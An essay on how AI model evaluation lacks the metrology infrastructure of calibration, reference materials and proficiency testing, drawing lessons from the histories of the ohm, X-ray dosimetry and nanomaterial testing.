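Britain divides the work between a body that maintains measurement standards and one that tests models, the UK AI Security Institute. According to Transformer, the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer also observes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that the British institute is more productive, but the reports may understate CAISI's findings because CAISI gives developers its results in confidence.

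The British institute's most widely useful product is Inspect, open software released in May 2024 that the International Network used as its shared tool for running evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works through them, and a "scorer" that grades the result. An evaluator can replace one part without rewriting the others, for instance swapping the solver to find out how much it affects the score. Inspect also logs each run, so another laboratory can see where two runs began to differ. The institute also publishes an engineering guide.

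In metrology terms, Inspect is the design of an instrument, but it does not include a model with a known correct score that laboratories could use to check their set-up.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national metrology institute, would be a natural place to develop such a reference model. Britain announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL in January 2026, but the centre held its launch event in November and has had little time to produce tools. NPL knows how to assign a value to a reference and state its uncertainty, while the AI Security Institute has access to unreleased models and people who know how they fail. A useful reference model would probably need both. In the United States, NIST already houses both kinds of expertise, but the guides published by its AI center, CAISI, do not yet offer a reference model.

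### France, the European Union and the metrology institutes

France's national metrology institute, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), has evaluated AI systems since 2008, much longer than most such institutes. In 2021 it introduced a certificate for the way a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI systems. LNE's auditors examine the company's procedures, so the certificate shows that the company tests its products in an orderly way, but not that any particular test is valid. Since 2025, LNE has also belonged to INESIA, France's national institute for evaluating AI, alongside the country's cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute and a government team that analyses digital platforms.

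The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and lets the Commission evaluate models itself. It also directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. The law therefore creates a need for validated tools, but few exist yet. The AI Office has some practical experience of this difficulty from taking part in the International Network's cybersecurity tests of agents in 2025.

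The world's metrology institutes have a joint forum on digital technology, which held a workshop on AI in March 2026. The institutes are interested in both using AI inside measuring instruments and measuring AI systems themselves. When an instrument uses AI, for example to correct a drifting sensor, an institute can compare the AI's output with a physical standard. Much of the NPL research that Adel and colleagues review is of this kind. There is usually no physical standard for measuring an AI system itself. Experience with AI in instruments helps with uncertainty and documentation, but it doesn't establish what a benchmark score should be traceable to.

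### What is missing

NIST offers calibrations, certified reference materials and laboratory accreditation for lengths, chemicals and much else. The AI programmes described above provide none of these in the usual sense. Another institute may offer something similar on a small scale, so these are gaps in the main public programmes and not necessarily in the whole field.

A reference material needs a certified value, a stated uncertainty and a way for laboratories to obtain it. NIST's closest equivalent is the sealed datasets of the AI Technology Evaluation, but laboratories cannot use them to check their own set-ups because the datasets are useful only if nobody else has them. A frozen open model with a certified score on a public set of tasks would be a better reference material. Other models might eventually learn the public tasks, but the frozen model could not because its weights would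 not change.

The AI Technology Evaluation measures a developer's model, whereas a calibration service would check a laboratory's test set-up and report how far off its results were. If a developer's own test gives 80 percent and NIST's gives 70, the developer cannot tell whether its test scores the model ten points too high or whether the two tests contain different questions.

The International Network's joint exercises are the closest AI equivalent to proficiency testing. NIST and NPL both know how to run a real proficiency test from their work in other fields.

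Qualified methods are the furthest away. NIST maintains a catalogue of metrics and measurement methods for AI, which it calls the Metrology Center. Anyone can propose an entry by filling in a form, which takes about half an hour, and the proposal then goes through public review. But NIST states that a listing is not an "endorsement, validation, or determination of suitability", which is almost exactly what qualification would have to provide. The entry for ARC-AGI, for instance, consists of a one-sentence description, a few labels and a reference to a paper on ARC-AGI-2, the version before ARC-AGI-3.

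The most likely first candidate may be a deepfake project called Guardians of Forensic Evidence. Forensic examiners have to decide whether a recording is genuine, and they have limited trust in the available detection tools because few people have tested them openly. In March, NIST planned to release a first kit of data, tools and benchmarks by September 2026 to show how reliable the detectors are. It wants the results to be "courtroom ready". Measuring a deepfake detector is a much narrower problem than measuring a general-purpose model. A detector performs one task, an evaluator who made the fake recordings knows the right answers, and the people who will rely on the result have already said what they need it for.

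## How long did reliable electrical measurement take?

Telegraph engineers in the 1850s lacked much the same things as AI evaluators do today: a calibration service, certified references and a routine way to compare laboratories. They had a usable standard of electrical resistance by 1865, but it turned out to be off by more than 1 percent. Laboratories around the world did not agree on electrical standards based on constants of nature until 1990.

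### Telegraph wires and a failed cable

A telegraph line in the 1850s consisted of batteries, a single wire and the earth, which carried the return current. Engineers needed to know the wire's resistance to work out how many battery cells the line required and to locate faults. But according to Jayson (2015), in *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*, the industry had no common standard of resistance, and each company used its own length of wire.

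In August 1858, the Atlantic Telegraph Company finished laying a cable nearly 2,000 miles long between Ireland and Newfoundland, but it failed within about a month. *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (Hunt, 2020) describes how the company's electrician, a surgeon named Wildman Whitehouse, had taken many measurements with instruments that only he used, so others could not easily relate his results to their own. The company dismissed Whitehouse and replaced him with the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Thomson wanted precise measurements of resistance and strict quality control. When he tested copper wire from four manufacturers, some samples had twice the resistance of others.

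A common unit of resistance would probably not have saved the cable. Hunt gives many reasons for the failure, and the company had planned to design, make and lay the cable within ten months of being launched. But the company had raised £350,000 for this one cable, so it had good reason to reject bad wire before laying it. It could write a limit on resistance into a contract only if it and the manufacturer used the same unit.

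### A coil that anyone could copy

In 1861 (1862 according to Jayson), the British Association for the Advancement of Science formed a committee on electrical standards. Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves* credits the initiative to Thomson and the cable engineer Fleeming Jenkin. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell also took a leading part.

The committee wanted an "absolute" unit, one derived from the units of length, mass and time. The unit of resistance in that system was far too small for practical work, so the committee multiplied it by a billion to get a unit that suited telegraph engineers. This unit was later named the ohm. The committee then needed physical standards with that resistance, and it used wire coils. Maxwell, quoted by the Museu Faraday in Lisbon, described their alloy as two parts silver to one part platinum. The committee had a set of coils made in 1865 and offered copies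 for sale, according to *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*. It also sent copies to laboratories in several countries.

### Why the copies agreed and were all wrong

Comparing two resistances is much easier than finding the true value of either. The usual instrument is a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit in which the current divides between two branches. One branch contains the unknown coil X and the standard S, and the other contains two resistors, A and B, whose ratio the operator knows. The operator adjusts that ratio until a sensitive detector between the midpoints of the branches shows no current. At that point:

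X / S = A / B

If A equals B, the two coils are equal. The operator can check that A equals B by swapping A and B and seeing whether the detector still shows no current. The procedure does not require the value of S in absolute units, so a laboratory can adjust a new coil until it matches the committee's, and another laboratory can copy that copy, before anyone knows the true resistance of any of them.

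To find the true value, somebody has to measure a resistance without using another resistance as the standard. The committee did this in 1863 and 1864 by spinning a coil of wire about a vertical axis. As the coil turns in the Earth's magnetic field, a current flows in it and deflects a small magnet that hangs at its centre. A stronger field would produce more current, but it would also pull the magnet back towards north more strongly, so the strength of the field cancels out. Apart from several corrections, the resistance is:

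R = π² N² a ω / tan φ

Here N is the number of turns, a is the coil's radius, ω is its rotation speed in radians per second and φ is the magnet's deflection angle. Suppose a coil with 300 turns and a radius of 15 cm spins five times a second and deflects the magnet by 5.7 degrees. Then R is about 4.2 billion centimetres per second. In this system resistance has the dimensions of a speed, and an ohm is a billion centimetres per second, so the coil's resistance is about 4.2 ohms.

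A 1 percent error in the radius causes a 1 percent error in the result. Once the committee used its result to adjust the standard coils, every accurate copy had the same error as the original.

Other physicists repeated the absolute measurement and got different answers. Lord Rayleigh and Arthur Schuster (1881) report in *On the Determination of the Ohm* that the British unit was nearly 2 percent too large according to Kohlrausch and nearly 1 percent too small according to Rowland, while H. Weber's results nearly matched the committee's. Rayleigh decided to repeat the measurement, partly because the committee's original apparatus and standard coils were in the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, where he worked. His experiments over the next two years showed that the unit was about 1.3 percent too small. Comparing copies of the unit could not have revealed this error, because the copies agreed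 with one another much more closely than with the definition.

### What the wrong ohm was good for

The error made no difference to an engineer locating a cable fault. Suppose a sound cable has a resistance of 6 units per mile, and an engineer on shore measures 900 units between the station and the point where the wire touches the sea. The fault is 150 miles away. If the unit is 1.3 percent too small, the true figures are about 5.92 ohms per mile and 888 ohms in total, which still put the fault 150 miles away. Contracts also worked if the buyer and the manufacturer had copies of the same coil.

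The error did matter when someone combined electrical measurements with mechanical ones. A true current of one ampere through 100 of the British units produces 98.7 watts of heat, but anyone who mistook those units for ohms would expect 100 watts. The builders of power stations in the 1880s needed to make that calculation, though few telegraph engineers had.

Many people had used the same wrong unit, so they could all correct their old results by multiplying them by 0.987. If every laboratory had kept its own coil, each would have needed its own correction, and some of the coils would have been lost.

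A frozen AI model with an agreed score could also be a useful reference, even if nobody knew how well the test measured ability. But the British coil was a standard for the right property, resistance, and only its value was wrong. If a benchmark measures the wrong property, no single factor can correct the old scores. The committee had also defined the ohm independently of its coils, so Rayleigh could check the coils against that definition, whereas most AI benchmarks have no such definition.

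### Congresses and national laboratories

Jayson reports that sixteen years after the committee made its coils, various countries were still using 15 different units of resistance, 12 of voltage and ten of current. The first International Electrical Congress, held in Paris in 1881, endorsed the British definitions. A commission then chose a column of mercury, instead of coils, to represent the ohm. The column was 106 cm long with a cross-section of one square millimetre. Werner Siemens, a German engineer and manufacturer, had proposed a mercury standard one metre long. No government ever gave this "legal ohm" legal force, according to *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* (Silsbee, 1949), a history by a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. By the 1893 Chicago congress, physicists recognised that 106.3 cm was much closer to the correct length.

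With mercury, an isolated laboratory could make its own ohm from written instructions, which was valuable when no country had a national laboratory to calibrate resistance coils. The Chicago congress also adopted instructions for the ampere, based on the rate at which a current deposits silver, and for the volt, based on a standard battery cell. Two sets of instructions would have been enough. By Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so any two of the units determine the third. With three independent standards, the law would need an awkward correction factor.

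Germany founded its national laboratory in 1887, Britain in 1900 (Silsbee gives 1899) and the United States in 1901. Their more accurate work showed that the units made from the instructions differed measurably from the absolute ones. In 1908, a conference in London kept the absolute definitions but created separate "international" units for practical use, with the ohm based on mercury, the ampere on silver, and the volt derived from the ohm and the ampere. Rayleigh, who presided, told the delegates he wondered whether the mercury column was "a fifth wheel to the coach", since absolute measurements had become so precise.

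Scientists from the American, British, French and German laboratories met in Washington in April and May 1910 to compare their standards. The German and British ohms, each based on that country's own mercury columns, differed by only 10 parts per million. The silver method worked less well, because solutions that touched filter paper gave deposits about 150 parts per million heavier. The group did not finish the instructions for silver but agreed on values for the coils and cells. These took effect on 1 January 1911, when the United States had to change its volt by 0.085 percent.

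### Drifting standards

Each laboratory then had to keep its ohm constant. The American laboratory used the average of ten coils, and the British and German laboratories used four each. Comparing the coils reveals a change in one of them, but if they all drift together, the unit drifts too and nobody in the laboratory notices. Work with mercury columns eventually showed that the German and British ohms had each risen by about 30 parts per million. The American ohm was steadier, which Silsbee attributes in large part to luck, since some of the coils had risen while others had fallen.

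In 1946, two separate calculations suggested that the American ohm had risen since 1939, one by 7.5 parts per million and the other by 8. The first relied on the International Bureau of Weights and Measures' belief that its reference coils were drifting upwards. The second compared American coils with British ones and assumed that each country's coils accounted for half of the relative change. The close agreement was a coincidence. The British laboratory checked its coils against others and found that they accounted for most of the relative change. The accepted estimate of the American change became 0.9 parts per million, which assumed that the International Bureau's coils had not drifted at all.

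In 1929, the responsible international committee endorsed a return to absolute units as the remedy. Laboratories first had to measure resistance more accurately in those units. The American and British laboratories eventually did so by four methods, which started from coils whose electrical properties they could calculate from their dimensions. Using more than one method helps to expose an error peculiar to one of them. The change took place on 1 January 1948, when one international ohm became 1.00049 absolute ohms. So the ohm that the British and German laboratories had agreed on to within 10 parts per million in 1910 was about 490 parts per million too large.

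### Standards from constants of nature

After 1948, laboratories still used coils and battery cells to maintain their units between absolute measurements. Physics eventually provided standards that do not drift. In 1980, Klaus von Klitzing discovered that a thin layer of semiconductor, when very cold and in a strong magnetic field, has a resistance that depends only on a whole number and two constants of nature:

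R = h / (i e²)

Here h is the Planck constant, e is the charge of the electron and i is a whole number. When i is 1, the resistance is about 25,813 ohms in any laboratory. The Josephson effect, which occurs in superconductors, does much the same for voltage, and some national laboratories had used it to maintain their volt since the early 1970s.

On 1 January 1990, laboratories around the world began to use agreed values for both effects. They could reproduce the quantum resistance far more consistently than they could determine its value in absolute ohms, so they agreed to treat it as 25,812.807 ohms. As with the British coils, their measurements agreed with one another before they knew the true value accurately. On 20 May 2019, the revised International System of Units (SI) gave h and e exact values, which made the quantum resistance exact as well. The ohm that laboratories had used since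 1990 changed by about two parts in 100 million.

### What set the pace

The first usable standard came in 1865, 7 years after the Atlantic cable failed. International agreement came 23 years after the failure if the Paris definitions of 1881 count, or 53 years after it if agreement means that the national laboratories used units of the same size. Standards based on constants of nature came into general use after 132 years, and the SI's definitions changed to match after 161. Each interval would be longer if counted from the first telegraph companies, which already needed a common unit.

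Trade and the telegraph engineers did most to shorten the first interval. Cable companies stood to lose a lot of money, and the committee included both cable builders and physicists who could design the experiments. The national laboratories made the 1911 agreement possible. They also gradually made the mercury and silver instructions unnecessary, because sending a coil to Washington for testing was much easier than setting up a mercury column.

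National rivalry probably caused the most delay before 1911, while countries held on to their own units. It contributed less to the later delay. German scientists wanted more experiments before the change to absolute units, but by 1929 most other countries supported the change and hoped to complete it in 1935. The measurements were not ready by then, so the international committee moved the date to 1940, and the Second World War delayed the change until 1948.

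By then there was also little commercial pressure to change units. Silsbee writes that the difference between international and absolute units was negligible in engineering. American electrical engineers formally asked for the change in 1928, but the difference most inconvenienced scientists who measured heat and physical constants, because they had to keep correcting for an error of a few hundredths of a percent.

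## How long did reliable radiation measurement take?

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and doctors were soon using them to treat tumours and skin diseases. Too little radiation left the disease untreated and too much burned the patient, so clinics needed to know the dose long before anyone could measure it. Clinics got a common unit in 1928. It took about eighty more years before hospitals delivered within 5 percent of the intended dose in more than nine in ten checks in an international audit.

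### Red skin and coloured pellets

Doctors first measured radiation by its effect on the patient's skin, and called the amount that turned it red an "erythema dose". Portmann (1931), in *A Discussion of the Methods Used for Measuring Roentgen-Ray Applied Intensity*, compared this to measuring the heat of a flame by how brown it makes a steak. Portmann quotes two definitions of the dose. One is the dose that faintly reddens or bronzes the skin of 80 percent of patients in ten to twenty days. The other requires hair loss after three weeks, or pronounced reddening in "a young blonde" after about five to seven days. The redness observed also varies with the patient's age, the part of the body, the penetrating power of the rays and the observer's colour vision. Half an erythema dose does not produce half as much redness, because no redness is visible below a certain dose.

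Chemical dosimeters replaced the skin as the measure of dose but still relied on the observer's eye. In 1902 Guido Holzknecht, a Viennese radiologist, introduced a salt mixture that changed colour under X-rays. He placed test strips on the patient and compared their final colour with a chart. According to an object description on Google Arts & Culture, radiation damage then declined significantly at his institute. This is plausible, since one doctor who always used the same chart and lamp could be fairly consistent.

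Clinics could not rely on early X-ray dose measurements to give the same result elsewhere. In 1904 Sabouraud and Noiré introduced the "pastille", a small capsule of a barium and platinum compound that changed colour when exposed to X-rays. ORAU's *Dr. Bordier's Chromoradiomètre (ca. 1911-1920)* describes a later version whose colour scale was still based on skin damage, with one tint for reddening, the next for dermatitis and the last for ulceration. Users could not compare the colours properly under certain kinds of light. The pastille's heavy atoms also absorb weakly penetrating X-rays far more strongly than skin does, so the same tint could mean a different skin dose if another clinic used a different X-ray tube.

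*Time-Line of the Evolution to the End of the 20th Century* (Mould, 2016) lists at least nine physical or chemical units that researchers proposed between 1902 and 1915. The units were based on different effects, including the blackening of film, fluorescence and the electrical resistance of selenium.

### Agreeing on a unit

Radium was easier to standardise because chemists could weigh it. In 1911 Marie Curie sealed about 22 milligrams of pure radium chloride in a glass tube. In March 1912, 14 years after the discovery of radium, a committee in Paris compared the tube with specimens from Vienna and adopted it as the international standard. A laboratory could then find out how much radium a sample contained by comparing its gamma rays with those of a certified copy of the standard. Doctors still could not use the standard to determine what dose a patient received from a sample, and it was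 even less help with X-ray machines, which contain no radium.

X-rays knock electrons out of air molecules, a process called ionization, and the resulting electric charge can be collected and measured. According to Mould, Perrin described the principle of the free-air ionization chamber in 1896, and Villard outlined a unit based on ionization in 1908. The first International Congress of Radiology, in London in 1925, put off defining a unit but created a committee, now called the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU).

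Portmann reports that several laboratories had built chambers of different designs and that their results agreed closely when compared. Because of that agreement, the second congress, in Stockholm in 1928, adopted the roentgen. One roentgen is the quantity of X-rays that produces one electrostatic unit of charge, about a third of a billionth of a coulomb, in a cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and normal pressure. The committee did not prescribe a design for the chamber, which worried some clinicians but let laboratories with different designs check their results against one another. Britain, Germany and the United States compared their standard chambers in 1931.

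### Inside a free-air chamber

Metrologists "realise" a unit when they produce a known amount of it from its definition. The National Bureau of Standards' *Design of Free-Air Ionization Chambers* (1957) explains how to do this for the roentgen.

The X-rays enter a shielded box through a hole about 1 cm wide in a thick metal disc, and pass between two metal plates without touching either. They eject fast electrons from the air, and each electron ionizes many more molecules along its path. A high voltage sweeps the charge to the plates. The instrument measures only the charge that reaches the middle section of one plate, called the collector. Guard plates on either side of the collector keep the electric field straight, so the length of beam that supplies the charge is known.

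Some fast electrons start in the measured stretch of air and produce part of their charge outside it, while others start outside and produce charge inside. If there is enough air in front of and behind the collector, these losses and gains cancel, a condition called electronic equilibrium. The plates must also be far enough apart for electrons travelling sideways to stop in the air. If electrons struck a nearby wall or came out of one, the charge would no longer depend on air alone, which is why the chamber is called "free-air".

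The volume V is the area of the hole multiplied by the effective length of the collector. For dry air at temperature T (in kelvin) and pressure P (in millimetres of mercury), the exposure in roentgens is:

X = Q / [V × (273.2 / T) × (P / 760)]

Here Q is the charge in electrostatic units. Suppose the hole has an area of 0.785 cm² and the collector is 10 cm long. V is then 7.85 cm³. At 20 °C and 750 mm, this volume holds as much air as 7.22 cm³ would under the standard conditions. If the chamber collects 72.2 units of charge, the exposure is 10 roentgens. The laboratory then corrects for humidity, for charge that recombines before it reaches the plates, for scattered X-rays, and for X-rays that the air absorbs between the hole and the collector.

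The calculation uses measurements of length, temperature, pressure and charge, and requires no other radiation instrument. The chamber can therefore establish the roentgen from more basic quantities, as Rayleigh's spinning coil did for the ohm. By 1957, the chambers of the larger national laboratories differed by only about 0.5 percent after corrections.

### From the national laboratory to the hospital

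A free-air chamber is a laboratory instrument, so hospitals use much smaller chambers with solid walls. To calibrate one, the national laboratory measures an X-ray beam with its free-air chamber, then removes that chamber and puts the small one exactly where the entrance hole had been. If the beam delivers 10 roentgens a minute and the small chamber shows 9.8, the laboratory certifies that users should multiply the small chamber's readings by 1.02 for that type of beam.

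A national laboratory cannot calibrate every hospital's instrument, so the chain usually includes a secondary laboratory. The secondary laboratory sends its best chamber to the national laboratory for calibration, then uses it to calibrate the hospitals' chambers in the same way. Many countries have no primary standard. In 1976 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a network of secondary laboratories, and the IAEA calibrates their standards free of charge. The network had 80 laboratories by 2010.

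In a presentation on American X-ray measurement, O'Brien (2024) puts the uncertainty at 0.9 percent at NIST and 1.5 to 4 percent at the next calibration facility, before the clinic adds its own. O'Brien also notes that a proficiency test shows whether a laboratory can do the work, but only a calibration makes its results traceable.

The primary instrument has changed little. The calibration procedure NIST (2026) issued in April still uses three free-air chambers, although they now measure "air kerma", the energy that X-rays transfer to electrons per kilogram of air.

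### From air to tissue

A tumour responds to the energy it absorbs, which the roentgen does not measure directly. In modern units, one roentgen releases 0.000258 coulombs of charge per kilogram of air. Producing each coulomb takes about 34 joules, so the air absorbs:

0.000258 × 34 ≈ 0.0088 joules per kilogram

Soft tissue absorbs roughly a tenth more than air in the same beam, and bone can absorb several times as much if the X-rays are not very penetrating. Doctors could therefore agree on the number of roentgens and still give different tissues very different doses.

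In 1912 Christen proposed a unit of energy per unit mass, but this better quantity had no official unit for another 41 years. The ICRU introduced the rad in 1953, equal to 0.01 joules absorbed per kilogram of any material. In 1975 an international conference replaced it with the gray, which is one joule per kilogram, or 100 rads.

More powerful machines made the change urgent. Faster electrons travel farther in air, so a free-air chamber for the most energetic beams would have to be impractically large. In the IAEA's *SSDL Newsletter No. 58* (2010), the French physicist Andrée Dutreix recalls that in the 1950s she and her colleagues had to measure a 25-million-volt beam with chambers calibrated at 200,000 volts. A millimetre of lead shielded a small pocket of air in each chamber's handle. The lead worked well at the lower voltage but led to unexpectedly large errors in the new beam. The calibration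 was valid only for the conditions in which the laboratory had made it.

Hospitals now follow published protocols that specify the measurement and every correction. The IAEA issued one in 1987 and a simpler one in 2000, based on the dose absorbed by water, which is a good substitute for soft tissue. The central equation of the later protocol is:

dose to water = M × N × k

M is the charge from the chamber, corrected for temperature, pressure and other conditions. N is the calibration coefficient, which the laboratory usually determines in the gamma rays of cobalt-60, and k adjusts it for the hospital's beam. If M is 20 billionths of a coulomb, N is 50 million grays per coulomb and k is 0.99, the dose is 0.99 grays. Older protocols started from a calibration in air and needed more conversion factors, which gave staff more chances to make mistakes. In 2008 and 2009, about 84 percent of the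 hospitals in the IAEA's audits used a protocol based on water.

### Limits that came before the unit

People were writing rules about exposure long before they could measure it.

| Date | Measurement | Rules on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1902–1904 | Colour-changing strips and pastilles | Albers-Schönberg publishes safety rules for radiologists (1903) |
| 1915–1921 | No common unit | Guidance on enclosures and shields, then detailed British recommendations |
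| 1925 | Units committee founded | Mutscheller and Sievert propose limits in erythema doses |
| 1928 | Roentgen adopted | |
| 1934 | Roentgen in use | International limit of 0.2 roentgens a day; American limit of 0.1 |

The earliest radiation safety rules could be followed without measuring dose. For example, Albers-Schönberg warned radiologists against testing an X-ray tube by holding a hand in front of it. But limits on exposure had to be stated in an agreed unit, and the European Environment Agency notes that the lack of one hampered effective protection standards until 1928.

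Arthur Mutscheller proposed that X-ray workers receive no more than a hundredth of an erythema dose in 30 days, or about 0.12 a year. Rolf Sievert independently proposed a tenth of an erythema dose a year. The close agreement between the two figures is weak confirmation, because both men used the same unreliable unit and reasoned in similar ways. Mutscheller relied on exposures at a few X-ray installations whose staff seemed healthy. Such evidence could reveal burns, but not a cancer that would appear twenty years later. Both men also assumed that some dose was low enough to do no harm.

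The American and international limits of 1934 were set in roentgens, so any laboratory with a calibrated chamber could check whether an employer complied. (The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) dates the American limit to 1936, when the committee published it.) The American limit was about 30 roentgens a year, compared with roughly 70 under Mutscheller's. The two 1934 limits differed partly because the Americans measured the radiation in air, while the international figure applied at the surface of the body, which scatters some radiation back.

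The better unit made the limits enforceable without adding any evidence that they were safe.

### Fifty years of dosimeters by post

A hospital can own a calibrated chamber and still give patients the wrong dose. In the 1970s or early 1980s, Hans Svensson, who later ran the IAEA's dosimetry section, visited a country that had a single cobalt machine. The mechanism that moved the radioactive source into position had failed, so the patients staff believed they had treated had received no radiation.

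The IAEA tried out postal checks in 1965 and 1966, WHO joined in 1968, and the regular service began in 1969. The IAEA posts small dosimeters to a hospital, whose staff place them in water and give them a specified dose, typically 2 grays. Until glass dosimeters replaced them in 2017, the dosimeters contained lithium fluoride, which stores some of the radiation's energy and releases it as light when heated. The IAEA calculates the dose from the light and compares it with the dose the hospital reported. If the hospital reports 2.00 grays and the IAEA finds 2.14, the deviation is 7 percent and the hospital fails.

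The acceptance limit is 5 percent, because the ICRU has argued that a difference that large may considerably change the outcome of treatment. Even a simple limit needs a precise definition. *Remote beam output audits* (Kry et al., 2018) reports that some auditing groups round the result before applying the limit, so a deviation of 5.4 percent passes with them and fails with others.

The IAEA also has its own dosimeters checked. Between 1996 and 2018, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and eight national laboratories gave them known doses 428 times. The average result was 0.1 percent too high, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percent, so the audit can easily detect a 5 percent error.

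The IAEA's *SSDL Newsletter No. 70* (2019) reports the share of results within the limit:

| Period | Within 5% at the first check |
|---|---|
| Early years of the service | About 50% |
| Early 1990s | 65–70% |
| About 2018 | 96–97% |

These are shares of audit results, and a hospital with several machines may have several results. The early failures were often large. In data up to 1987 from 686 centres, 11 percent were wrong by more than 20 percent. *50 Years of the IAEA/WHO postal dose audit programme for radiotherapy* (Izewska, Bokulic and colleagues, 2020) gives a recent figure of 99 percent. The newsletter shows that this is the share after hospitals have had a second try.

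Until 1996, the IAEA told a hospital that failed its test how large the error was. Pedro Andreo, who then led the section, recalls that staff could easily adjust the next test irradiation, but that it was hard to show any benefit to patients. The IAEA therefore began telling hospitals only that something was wrong and sending them a second set of dosimeters. If the problem persists, a local or international expert helps find the cause, visiting with a portable measuring kit if necessary. An organiser of proficiency tests for AI laboratories could do the same, since a laboratory that learns it scored six points too low may adjust its settings until the gap disappears.

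Some failures came from mistakes in the test rather than wrong doses to patients. Staff often put the dosimeter in the wrong place or made an arithmetical error on the form, and better instructions roughly halved the number of trivial mistakes. The early figures also leave out many hospitals. In the 1990s only about 60 percent of the dosimeters came back, compared with more than 90 percent in 2000, and nobody knows how the missing hospitals would have done.

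It is also hard to say how much of the improvement the audits caused. In the ten years to 2018, 96 percent of results from regular participants passed, compared with 88 percent from first-time participants, but well-run hospitals may be more likely to keep taking part. Hospitals have also been replacing old cobalt machines with modern accelerators, which do better. The IAEA itself credits much of the improvement to advances in dosimetry. The most direct evidence for the audits is the errors they find, such as the 15 that the IAEA identified and resolved in 2009.

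Secondary laboratories can also make errors and pass them on to every hospital they serve. When the IAEA audited these laboratories between 1982 and 1992, about 10 percent of 230 results were off by more than 3.5 percent. From 1997 to 2018, that share was about 2 percent.

### What set the pace

| Milestone | Year | Years after 1895 |
|---|---|---|
| Common unit for X-rays | 1928 | 33 |
| National standards agree to about 0.5% | 1957 | 62 |
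| International calibration network | 1976 | 81 |
| More than 90% of audit results within 5% | By 2010 | 115 |
| 96–97% within 5% | By 2018 | 123 |

The last two intervals describe low- and middle-income countries, which the IAEA's service covers. Many richer countries had their own calibration and audit services earlier, but errors still occur there. The American audit centre in Houston reported in 2010 that 5 to 6 percent of US beams failed its criteria at the first measurement. Each year, about a fifth of the institutions it had visited had at least one failing beam.

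Perrin had described the chamber by 1896 and Villard had outlined a suitable unit by 1908, so a lack of scientific ideas explains little of the first interval. Competing units probably caused much of the delay. Laboratories also had to show that their chambers agreed before an international congress would choose a unit. The national laboratories that had compared electrical standards before the First World War could then take on the roentgen.

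Hospitals reached agreement half a century after the national laboratories did in 1957, and the reasons for the delay were more ordinary. When the IAEA looked into poor results in the 2000s, it blamed outdated equipment in the former Eastern bloc and a shortage of qualified medical physicists in Latin America. In 2008, about 4 percent of results were still outside the limit after the second check, because the hospital either had not responded or lacked the resources to fix the problem.

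## How long did nanomaterial testing take?

Nanomaterials resemble AI more closely than electricity or X-rays do, because they are varied, change quickly and were sold while scientists were still working out how to test them. Their particles have at least one dimension between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and companies use them in products such as sunscreens, paints and batteries. The United States announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large public research programme, in 2000. The first international test guideline specifically for nanomaterials came out 17 years later, and several others are still unfinished.

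### Why existing tests failed

Three assumptions that toxicologists can usually make when testing an ordinary chemical can be wrong for nanoparticles: that samples with the same formula behave alike, that the substance spreads evenly through the test liquid, and that it doesn't affect the measuring instrument.

Two powders with the same formula may differ in particle size, shape and coating, and therefore in toxicity. Size matters partly because particles react with their surroundings at the surface. For spherical particles:

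surface area per gram = 6 / (density × diameter)

Titanium dioxide has a density of about 4 grams per cubic centimetre, so a gram of particles 24 nanometres wide has about 60 square metres of surface, and a gram of particles ten times as wide has about 6. If the surface causes the harm, a gram of the smaller particles is about ten times the dose of a gram of the larger ones. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues (2025) report in *25 years of research and regulation* that scientists still have not settled whether to state a dose as mass, surface area or number of particles.

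Particles also clump together. *Interlaboratory Evaluation of in Vitro Cytotoxicity and Inflammatory Responses to Engineered Nanomaterials* (Xia, Hamilton and colleagues, 2013) examined titanium dioxide particles that were about 24 nanometres wide under an electron microscope but measured 209 nanometres by light scattering in water, presumably because most of them had stuck together. Particles may also sink onto the cells at the bottom of a dish or float away from them, so the cells receive more or less than the stated concentration.

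Proteins in blood or serum coat nanoparticles. Without this coating, the particles can stick to cells strongly enough to damage them, according to *Improving Quality in Nanoparticle-Induced Cytotoxicity Testing by a Tiered Inter-Laboratory Comparison Study* (Nelissen, Haase and colleagues, 2020). A laboratory that leaves serum out of the test liquid may therefore find a toxic effect that would not occur in the body.

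Some standard measurements are meaningless for particles. For example, regulators often predict whether a chemical will build up in animals from the ratio in which it divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol, at equilibrium. Insoluble particles never reach that equilibrium.

Finally, nanoparticles can interfere with the test. In the MTS assay, a common test of cell survival, living cells turn a reagent into a coloured product, and an instrument measures how much light the product absorbs. Nanoparticles also absorb and scatter light, so they can make dead cells look alive.

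### From the first funding to legal requirements

| Milestone | Year | Years after 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| US National Nanotechnology Initiative announced | 2000 | 0 |
| US Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory | 2004 | 4 |
| ISO committee on nanotechnologies | 2005 | 5 |
| OECD working party on nanomaterials | 2006 | 6 |
| NIST's gold nanoparticle reference materials | About 2008 | 8 |
| EU definition of a nanomaterial | 2011 | 11 |
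| First OECD guideline written for nanomaterials | 2017 | 17 |
| EU chemicals law amended to require data on nanomaterials | 2018 | 18 |
| OECD guideline on particle size | 2022 | 22 |

The US National Cancer Institute set up the Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory with NIST and the FDA to test particles intended for cancer treatment. Biomedical laboratories could check their instruments with NIST's gold particles, which were about 10, 30 and 60 nanometres in size.

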